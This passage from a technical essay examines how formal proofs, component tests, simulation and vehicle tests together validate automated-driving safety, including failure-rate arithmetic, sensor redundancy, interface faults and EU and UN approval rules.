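R1 forbids impacts at any speed, so the proof doesn't show how fast the car is going when a violation leads to an impact. SENSE may overstate the pedestrian's distance by one centimetre more than ε, or it may miss her altogether, in which case the car hits her at 50 km/h. Without a further argument, engineers have to treat every violation as a possible impact above 40 km/h. The components together may therefore violate their specifications in only one encounter in a million, and it takes about 3 million encounters without a violation to support that figure. If SENSE is still allowed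 40% of the violations, testing SENSE alone takes 7.5 million.

At ten pedestrians an hour, recording 7.5 million pedestrians takes 750,000 hours, and all of the recordings need reference data. Testing the whole vehicle against the same norm would take 3 × 10⁹ hours, which is 4,000 times as long. But the comparison again assumes that ordinary encounters represent the dangerous ones. This is much harder to defend at a failure probability of one in a million, where a single unusual kind of crossing could account for all the permitted failures.

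Engineers could instead prove a separate requirement for each severity class, with looser tolerances for the worse classes. Take the stopping-distance example at 50 km/h, with ε at one metre and braking of at least 7 m/s², and suppose that PLAN keeps braking once it has started. If SENSE places the pedestrian e metres too far away, the car begins to brake e − ε metres too late to stop. It then hits her at a speed u of at most

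u² = 2 × 7 × (e − ε)

The table gives the largest error that keeps the impact below each speed limit. The last column assumes that SENSE may use the whole allowance.

| SENSE's error is at most | Worst possible impact | Allowed probability of a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | None | 1% |
| 1.6 m | 10 km/h | 0.1% |
| 3.2 m | 20 km/h | 0.01% |
| 6.0 m | 30 km/h | 0.001% |
| 9.8 m | 40 km/h | 0.0001% |

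With these tolerances, a two-metre error no longer counts against the one-in-a-million limit. Only errors above 9.8 metres count, and most of these occur when SENSE misses a pedestrian completely. The limit is therefore much easier to meet, but engineers still need 3 million clean encounters to demonstrate this, because that number depends only on p. They also need a new proof for each class, with matching tolerances for ACT.

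Driving more slowly reduces the number of test encounters needed. A car that stays below 40 km/h can't hit anyone at a higher speed, so the strictest remaining limit is 0.001%. Testing against that limit takes 300,000 encounters instead of 3 million.

### Measuring the finished vehicle instead

Precautionary safety, the method that Krook and colleagues compare with theirs, relies mainly on this adjustment of speed. For each starting speed, engineers simulate the finished car's collision avoidance and record how often it hits a pedestrian and at what speed. Suppose the car approaches at 60 km/h on an urban road where the exposure is 10,000 hours, and the simulation gives a 5% probability of an impact at 10–20 km/h. The expected time between such impacts is 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 hours. The norm requires at least a million hours, so the car may not drive at 60 km/h there. To drive at the road's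 full 70 km/h, it would have to reduce the probability at that speed to 1%.

This method accounts for severity directly, because the simulation produces an impact speed and engineers can compare each class with its own norm. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) generalises the method and adapts the limits on the car's driving to the current situation. Its simulated case study examines the trade-off between hitting a jaywalking pedestrian and being hit by the vehicle behind.

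However, the results apply only to the simulated version, and developers learn whether a design is good enough only after building it. The simulation also needs a model of how SENSE fails. *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* lists models of event exposure, sensing, perception, actuation and closed-loop behaviour among the requirements for such evidence. Engineers can easily simulate 3 million encounters, but if they fitted the model of SENSE to a few thousand recorded ones, the simulation adds no evidence about failures that happen once in a million. Precautionary safety therefore also needs rare-event data on perception, although it can use the same data for every severity class without another proof.

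### Redundant sensors and the 10⁵-hour estimate

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundancy as a way around such small probabilities. Their design has three sensing subsystems that use different technologies, and it considers a situation safe if at least two of them do. A dangerous miss then requires two subsystems to miss the danger at once. Suppose each subsystem misses with probability at most p, and for every pair

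P(both miss) ≤ c p²

If the subsystems fail independently, c is 1. There are three pairs of subsystems, so the combined system misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, which are detections of dangers that don't exist, so the total probability of failure is at most 6cp².

With c = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each subsystem can be allowed to fail about once in 77,000 hours. This figure is the source of the claim that about 10⁵ hours of recordings, instead of 10⁹, are enough to validate sensing. The 10⁵ is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and 95% confidence would take about 230,000 hours. The required hours grow with the square root of c, so dependence that raises c to 100 multiplies them by ten.

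The result depends on c. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because radar works in bad weather but has trouble with irrelevant metal objects, while the reverse is true of cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but they expect it to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but a test of the proposed size can't confirm it. If two subsystems never miss together in 230,000 hours, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a joint miss is below 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. They already knew this, because two subsystems can't fail together more often than one of them fails alone. The design needs the probability to be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each pair.

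Berk and colleagues also studied majority voting among sensors and conclude that testing such a system is feasible if its errors depend only weakly on each other. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) considers two sensing systems that each fail once in 10⁴ hours. Multiplying their failure rates gives one joint failure in 10⁸ hours. The goal is one in 10⁷ hours, which is still met if c is 10 but not if c is 100.

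Car industry standards give redundancy less credit. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 26262 lets engineers develop redundant channels to a lower integrity level only if each channel meets the original safety requirement on its own. Warg and colleagues would replace such rules with ordinary probability calculations, so that several modest sensing blocks could together satisfy a very strict requirement. That would help developers of automated cars, but it would make the safety case depend on a value of c that nobody can measure directly.

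### Where the effort goes

Krook and colleagues expect savings because engineers can make recordings early, reuse them after changes and evaluate them without any impacts, not because fewer encounters are needed. Reuse probably saves the most. A team that releases 20 versions of its software would have to drive 300,000 hours for each one to test the whole vehicle against even the mildest norm. Replaying recordings to 20 versions of SENSE takes only computing time.

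Reusing the same encounters to test successive versions weakens the test, though. A version of SENSE exactly at the permitted limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the results for 20 such versions were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The team therefore needs fresh encounters to test the version it intends to release.

Other work grows because engineers have to build the models, find a proof and produce reference data for every encounter. Krook and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods may be worthwhile only for some systems or some requirements. ACT still needs closed-loop tests. Showing that the share of brake failures is as low as 0.3% takes 1,000 independent braking tests, which a track can provide, but a share of 0.3 in a million takes 10 million, which is too many for any track. Evidence about rare brake failures has to come from other sources,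 such as logs from large numbers of cars with the same brakes. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) treats the acting part of the vehicle as the smallest concern, because it typically relies on redundant hardware and engineers have established methods for checking it.

The method's simplicity also makes it conservative, since it counts every violation as a collision. Most violations are harmless, such as a 1.7-metre error on a pedestrian who is still 33 metres away. Oboril and colleagues try to make the estimate less conservative. They count a perception error only if it changes the planner's judgement from unsafe to safe, and multiply the rate of such errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where one would cause a collision. For following other vehicles on German highways, they estimate that perception may make errors at a rate of up to 10⁻⁵ if collisions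 are to stay a million hours apart. This is ten times the rate that would be allowed if every error counted as a collision.

However, the multiplication assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy spray from a lorry could cause both at once, by hiding the vehicle ahead and making that vehicle's driver brake. Adding the component shares doesn't require this assumption, but extrapolating from pedestrians on the pavement to pedestrians on the road requires a similar one.

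### Estimates of the savings

Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Functional decomposition*, made the first numerical estimate of how much splitting up the driving function reduces testing. They studied a highway system in nine scenarios, such as following, changing lanes and reaching the end of a traffic jam. They described each scenario by parameters such as speed and the position of the sun, divided each parameter's range into steps, and counted the tests needed to cover the combinations. Three-way coverage means that every combination of values of any three parameters occurs in at least one test.

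| Required coverage | Tests of the complete system | Tests of separate functions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way | 6.8 million | 50,000 | About 130 times |
| Ten-way | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | About 20 times |

Part of the reduction comes from the fact that many parameters affect only some functions. The sun's position affects perception but not braking, so engineers don't need to repeat each braking test for every position of the sun. They can also pool the perception tests of similar scenarios. The rest of the reduction depends on the assumption that simpler functions fail from simpler causes. If a test of one function can combine one fewer parameter than a test of the complete system, the number of tests falls by about a factor of ten.

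These figures are calculated, and nobody ran the tests. Amersbach and Winner call their choice of parameters and steps slightly arbitrary. They took the range of three-way to ten-way coverage from failure data in other industries because none existed for automated driving. At ten-way coverage, even the reduced number of tests is far more than anyone could run. Amersbach's dissertation, *Functional Decomposition Approach* (2020), estimates a reduction of up to two orders of magnitude, depending strongly on the required coverage and the step size. Coverage also isn't directly linked to a violation probability, so reducing the number of tests by a factor of 130 here doesn't translate into 130 times fewer encounters for M3. The 2019 study leaves open whether tests of separate functions can fully replace tests of the complete system. It derives the pass criteria for each function by fault tree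 analysis or similar methods, and a formal proof like the one Krook and colleagues assume would partly address whether separate tests are enough.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) ran both approaches and compared them in *ScenicProver*. Their tool combines proofs, simulation tests and assumptions about components into one probability for the whole system. It adds failure probabilities, as in the split among SENSE, PLAN and ACT, and multiplies confidence levels. In one case study, a car brakes automatically behind another vehicle. It has a radar that is accurate if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, a laser sensor that is accurate in clear air, and a camera without any guarantee. The software uses the median of the three distances. The researchers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the median is accurate whenever the radar and the laser both are. The vehicle ahead was wide enough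 and the air was clear in 35% of the simulated situations, so the researchers spent all their simulation time on the other 65%.

After eight hours of simulation, the tool, which combines proof with testing, guaranteed with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the whole system for the same time guaranteed 91.55% at the same confidence, and the tool needed only 15 minutes to exceed that. In a second case study, in which a drone flew along a wall in wind, the tool guaranteed 99.81% and whole-system testing 99.61%. The proof covered 53% of the drone's situations, leaving the rest to test, and the upper bound on the failure probability fell by about the same proportion, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

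The comparison is fair in its use of computing time, but the gain depends on the researchers' assumptions. They accepted the accuracy of the radar and the laser as a manufacturer's guarantee and assumed that full braking slows the car as specified in at least 99% of cases. Establishing those figures would require tests of its own. The whole study also took place in simulation, with artificial sensor errors, and the remaining tests ran the closed loop. The results are therefore evidence that splitting a system up saves effort, but they don't measure what open-loop tests save. The 94.59% guarantee is also far from one violation in a million encounters.

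The two case studies differed most in how long the proofs took to write. The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, which was about as complex, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Because Lean checks every proof, the researchers don't have to trust the tool that wrote it. If this carries over to models like M1 to M4, writing the proofs may become one of the quicker parts of the method, and most of the effort will go into recording encounters and establishing what was really there.

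## Why tests of the whole vehicle remain

SENSE, PLAN and ACT may each pass their tests against M3, M1 and M4, and a machine-checked proof may show that the models together rule out a collision. The vehicle can still hit someone if the specifications don't fit the real vehicle, or if a component passed its tests without meeting its specification. Tests of the complete vehicle can reveal both kinds of mistake, and the law requires some of these tests however good the component evidence is.

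### Specifications that don't add up

Researchers in UNICARagil, the German project that built vehicles from separately approved modules, used a fault tree to find what could make the safety approval of a single module unsound. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, here the unsound approval, and identifies its possible causes, then the causes of each of those. The researchers then drew diagrams of a vehicle's functions and a generic test bench, and searched for further causes in the parts where the tree had none.

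One possible cause of failure in the whole vehicle is a missing function. In UNICARagil's design, the planner took the car's position from a camera-based source, while the controller that follows the planned path used satellite positioning, wheel motion and inertial sensors. Suppose the two positions differ by 40 centimetres, and the planner starts each new path where its own source places the car. The controller measures a 40-centimetre error and steers sideways to remove it. The next path starts at the car's new position, so the controller measures the same error again, and the car keeps drifting even though both modules meet their specifications. The researchers had to add a function that removes the offset.

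An attempted proof would reveal this fault if the model had a separate variable for each position estimate, because the prover could not then show that the car stays near its path. M1 to M4 use a single, exact position x for the car, so a proof based on them would succeed despite the fault. A proof therefore reveals the fault only if the modeller already suspects that the two estimates may differ.

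Proofs are most useful when a function is present but wrongly specified. If the specification for PLAN ignores the braking distance and the assumptions about the obstacle are sound, the proof attempt fails. But a proof only checks the specification against R1, so it can't show that R1 is incomplete.

Modules can also disagree at their interfaces. UNICARagil's modules at one point used inconsistent definitions of the yaw angle, the direction in which the car points. If one team measures it anticlockwise from east and another clockwise from north, both get 45° on a road running north-east, so a short test on a straight section would not reveal the mismatch. When the road bends 10° to the left, one value rises to 55° and the other falls to 35°. Each team's own tests would still pass, because each team writes its test inputs in its own convention.

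A proof of the breakdown would not reveal the mismatch, because the model has one symbol for the angle, and the mistake arises when two teams translate that symbol into code. The missing unit in M2 could cause the same kind of mismatch if the planning team read the 10 as km/h and the team selecting recordings read it as m/s. Proofs about the source code could help if they cover both sides of the interface. Otherwise, engineers have to connect the two modules and run them together. For the yaw angle, driving through one bend without traffic is enough.

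Modules can also interfere with each other through shared resources. The researchers give the example of a function with no safety role that develops a fault and floods a data bus, the cable that several devices use to exchange messages, so that a safety-related function can no longer send its data. If a request for full braking arrives 0.3 seconds late, a car at 70 km/h travels another 5.8 metres before it starts to slow.

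M1 to M4 contain no bus, so the request reaches ACT instantly in the proof. Engineers could add the bus and its capacity to the model and then prove that urgent messages always arrive within a stated time, but they have to think of the effect first. Devices in a car can also affect each other through a shared processor, the power supply, heat or radio interference, and nobody can show that such a list is complete. A proof derives one formal statement from others, so it does not cover effects missing from all of them.

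The researchers turned each cause into a rule for developers. For example, the description of an interface should include the permitted values, their timing, the possible sequences and the ways the signal can fail. The contracts from a proof already provide part of this description. M4, with the added delay, specifies which requests ACT accepts, how large its error may be and how late it may respond. Another rule requires a separate search for unwanted interference, which no contract replaces. The researchers acknowledge that engineers can't directly verify compliance with some of the rules, and that the rules alone aren't enough to approve modules separately.

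### Component tests that mislead

In the other half of the fault tree, the specification is correct but the test is faulty. A test bench has to model everything around the component, including each interface created by separating it from the rest of the vehicle, and these models may be wrong. A test of the complete vehicle on a real road does not need them.

UNICARagil divided the system between the controller and the actuators because the same actuators were meant to work on several vehicles with different controllers. Engineers therefore needed a valid model of the actuators to test the controller. Testing with the real actuators would have avoided the need for a model, but any change to them could then have invalidated the controller's approval. Krook and colleagues instead divided the system so that M4 covers everything from the request to the car's actual acceleration. Testing ACT on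 a track therefore requires no actuator model, but new brakes require new tests. In both designs, the proof does not establish whether a bench reproduces the real inputs.

A test can also apply the wrong pass criterion, or the component may not output what the criterion needs. Suppose engineers want to know whether a planner has recognised a stop sign, but the planner outputs only a path. If the path ends at the line, the planner could be reacting to the sign or to a car waiting there. A proof helps a great deal here because it supplies a criterion, which lets engineers compare the braking request with M1 without knowing what caused the request.

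Finally, engineers may choose the wrong test cases. The savings that Amersbach and Winner estimated depend partly on leaving out conditions that a function doesn't respond to. Their example is a planner that can treat a hedge and a wall the same, since the car can't drive through either. The UNICARagil researchers object that a planner may also estimate how likely a pedestrian is to come through, and a pedestrian is more likely to come through a hedge with gaps than a two-metre wall. A learned planner might use other data to tell them apart even if it doesn't receive the object's class, and perception may take longer to detect one than the other. Experts in the same project had also overlooked the importance of yaw acceleration for the controller.

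A proof reduces this risk for a simple safety controller, whose few inputs all appear in its formula. It doesn't help much with SENSE, because M3 leaves out the light, clothing and background that might make a pedestrian hard to detect.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, requires the final safety validation to be done on the vehicle. It recommends test methods for each level of the design, but lists user tests under real-life conditions only at vehicle level. The UNICARagil researchers attribute this emphasis partly to the lack of any process for supervising how developers derive requirements for modules. A checked proof would fill part of that gap, but under the standard it can't replace vehicle validation.

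ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. Developers have to test known hazardous situations and also look for unknown ones. A proof can't reveal a situation that its model leaves out, so developers have to look for these by driving in the real ODD or searching large archives of recordings.

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, type approval may not rest on computer simulation alone, and the approval authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. In one test, a car ahead brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² or more. Others include junctions and roundabouts on public roads. The authority also checks how the system reacts to a simulated fault in a single unit.

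Some of these tests cover matters that R1 omits. The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for an object it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. This limits the phantom braking that M3 permits. The tests must also confirm that the system obeys traffic rules and doesn't block the lane by stopping too often.

The minimum set of tests covers much less than the proof does. Its pedestrian targets move at no more than 5 km/h, which is half the limit in M2 even if the unit there is km/h. For conditions that the authority doesn't test, the manufacturer must demonstrate that the vehicle stays under safe control, and must document that the system works at every permitted load. A proof and component tests could support the manufacturer's case for a running pedestrian or a fully loaded car, and the physical tests would check a few points of that case.

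The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 kept these provisions and added more tests of complete vehicles. EU rules had limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type and year, and the amendment is a step toward lifting that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people on or crossing the path ahead. The tests place the smallest object the system must detect behind a curve, on a ramp and just after a ramp. The car tilts on a ramp, so the tests include the kind of change in camera angle that can make a distance estimate wrong.

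The UN regulation on driverless systems was still open to objections in early December 2026. Foretellix, which sells testing software, writes in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that assessors will judge whether virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the claims in the safety case. A manufacturer can therefore use one type of test to fill a gap in another, if it documents how.

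The UN text also gives assessors more freedom than the EU's fixed list. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a European Commission proposal on the draft, assessors choose confirmatory tests partly based on the claims in the safety case and may run them virtually. A manufacturer who claims that a proof covers every pedestrian up to 10 km/h could expect a test at that limit. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, similarly reports that under the draft of the companion UN text, authorities would examine whether each test environment suits its purpose and could demand demonstrations, audits or more tests.

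### What practitioners say and do

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Eight described a series of tests that starts with models and adds real software, hardware and finally the vehicle. They treated these tests as complementary and often went back to earlier ones when the software changed. One said that software simulation is enough for some functions but can't reveal hardware failures or delays, a limit shared by proofs that don't model the bus or processor.

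Another interviewee reported that learned models may behave differently after engineers compress them and install them on the car's computer. An open-loop check that replays recordings to the workstation version of SENSE therefore doesn't test the version that drives the car. Engineers also described critical failures that occur only occasionally and that they can't reproduce. Nobody had a general solution, or a reliable way to tell when the tested scenarios were sufficient. The study interviewed only nine people, seven of them found through the researchers' own contacts, and it relies on what they said about their companies' practice.

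*Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people, 59 of them from research institutes. Of the 100 respondents, 74% tested online and 55% offline, with many doing both. Industry practitioners leaned towards offline testing and researchers towards online testing. The study links online testing to real-time evaluation of the whole system and offline testing to controlled, repeatable experiments, so its terms only roughly match closed and open loop. Of the 80 respondents who worked on systems with separate modules, 60 tested individual modules, but only 21 of those 60 also tested the complete system.

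Of those 60 respondents, 70% tested perception and 65% tested planning, but only 27% tested control. According to the 2022 argument, only control needs a closed loop through the car. The survey doesn't show that companies neglect testing control, because it counts people rather than tests and most of the respondents who tested modules were researchers.

A third study, *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), asked 21 practitioners at one large car company which testing problems matter most. Four of them proposed 12 questions, and five rated the questions for importance and urgency. The top two, at 4.4 out of 5, were how end-to-end architecture changes testing and how to argue that testing of end-to-end systems is complete. Next came how to establish that a simulation is credible, at 4.2. A question about reusing safety evidence after frequent software updates scored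 3.8. Component specifications offer an answer to that last question, but mainly for modular systems, and the practitioners were most worried about end-to-end systems, for which M1 and M3 don't exist.

The practitioners also commented on 17 research papers. Many of their own test scenarios still came from logs that they couldn't freely alter, and they were working to replace fixed traffic with vehicles that react. One artificial attack on perception was familiar to them because their systems had sometimes missed part or all of a pedestrian due to the colour of the person's clothes. Such a failure would violate M3, and engineers could check for it on recordings that include people in those clothes.

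### Limits of closed-loop tests

Closed-loop simulation avoids some weaknesses of recordings but has its own. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues objected that a simulator validated for one driving policy may give misleading results for another. For example, if engineers fit a pedestrian model to encounters with cars that either stopped or drove past at full speed, they have no data on how people respond when a new planner slows the car to 15 km/h and keeps it rolling.

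*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulation differs from the road. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, while a harder one leads engineers to spend time on failures that can't happen. Earlier work had found that different simulators give different results for the same driving system and failures found in simulation only partly recur on physical vehicles. Even a single simulator may give different results when engineers repeat the same test.

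Of the 235 studies, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 94% reported some measurement or validation. Only 61, about a quarter, measured more than one of four things: the sensor signals, the driving behaviour, the vehicle's motion and the safety outcome. For example, a study that makes simulated images look more like photographs may not establish whether the car then brakes for the same pedestrians as on the road. Even the 61 studies don't necessarily show which difference changed a test result from pass to fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for reporting by component, with evidence chosen to fit the claim.

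Component specifications would make that easier. If a simulated car stops too early, engineers can compare the simulated position errors with M3 and the simulated braking with M4 to see which one departs from measurements. For SENSE, a recording has an advantage over simulation because its signals come from real sensors. The interviewees similarly said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception.

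Track tests use a real car but cover few situations, so engineers have to generalise from them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that most test methods assume that a system which passes a critical test will also pass less critical ones, and that this doesn't generally hold for driving software. A car might stop for a pedestrian from 50 km/h but try to pass in front of her at 40 km/h. Most methods also assume that a system which completes a manoeuvre from one state would complete it from every state along the way.

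A planner with a proof needs neither assumption. The proof of the stopping rule covers every speed in the model, so engineers don't have to infer the result at 40 km/h from the one at 50 km/h. A fair comparison is therefore between the unproved assumptions of the formal model and those of the simulator or the track. The formal model has fewer assumptions, and they are explicit, but it leaves out many effects that are automatically present in a track test.

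### Which tests a proof replaces

Krook and colleagues claim only that open-loop checks are possible "in certain instances". The UNICARagil researchers had a broader aim. They hoped that approving modules separately would eventually make tests of the complete system unnecessary, mainly so that a change to one module would require new approval only for that module. The table shows what follows from the two positions and the current rules for a modular vehicle with a proof of R1.

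| Test | After the proof |
|---|---|
| Vehicle tests of whether the component requirements together ensure R1 | Unnecessary for every case the model covers |
| Measuring the collision rate of the whole vehicle after each change to SENSE | Replay can replace it if the recordings fit the car's driving and the failure probability is measurable |
| Repeating the perception tests after a change to the brake controller | Unnecessary if the car moves much as before |
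| Braking on a track | Remains, but needs no pedestrian targets or other traffic |
| Running the connected modules on the car's own computers | Remains, because of interfaces, timing and interference |
| Driving on roads in the ODD | Remains, to check M2 and find situations nobody listed |
| Tests of unnecessary braking and traffic rules | Remain, because R1 doesn't cover them |
| Physical tests for type approval | Remain by law in the EU |

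The remaining vehicle tests look for faults rather than measure an accident rate, and some of them can be much shorter. If an interface fault shows up in at least 1% of trips, 300 trips have at least a 95% chance of revealing it. Engineers would have to repeat these trips after an update that changes an interface or the load on a processor, but 300 trips are feasible for every release, unlike the 300,000 hours of driving needed to measure an accident rate.

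Rare interference is harder to find. A data bus that jams once in 100,000 hours would probably pass any affordable vehicle test, and the component tests and the proof would miss the fault too. If engineers suspect the bus, they can reduce the risk by deliberately overloading it in tests. Otherwise they depend on data from cars already in service, which the EU regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse for safety-relevant incidents.
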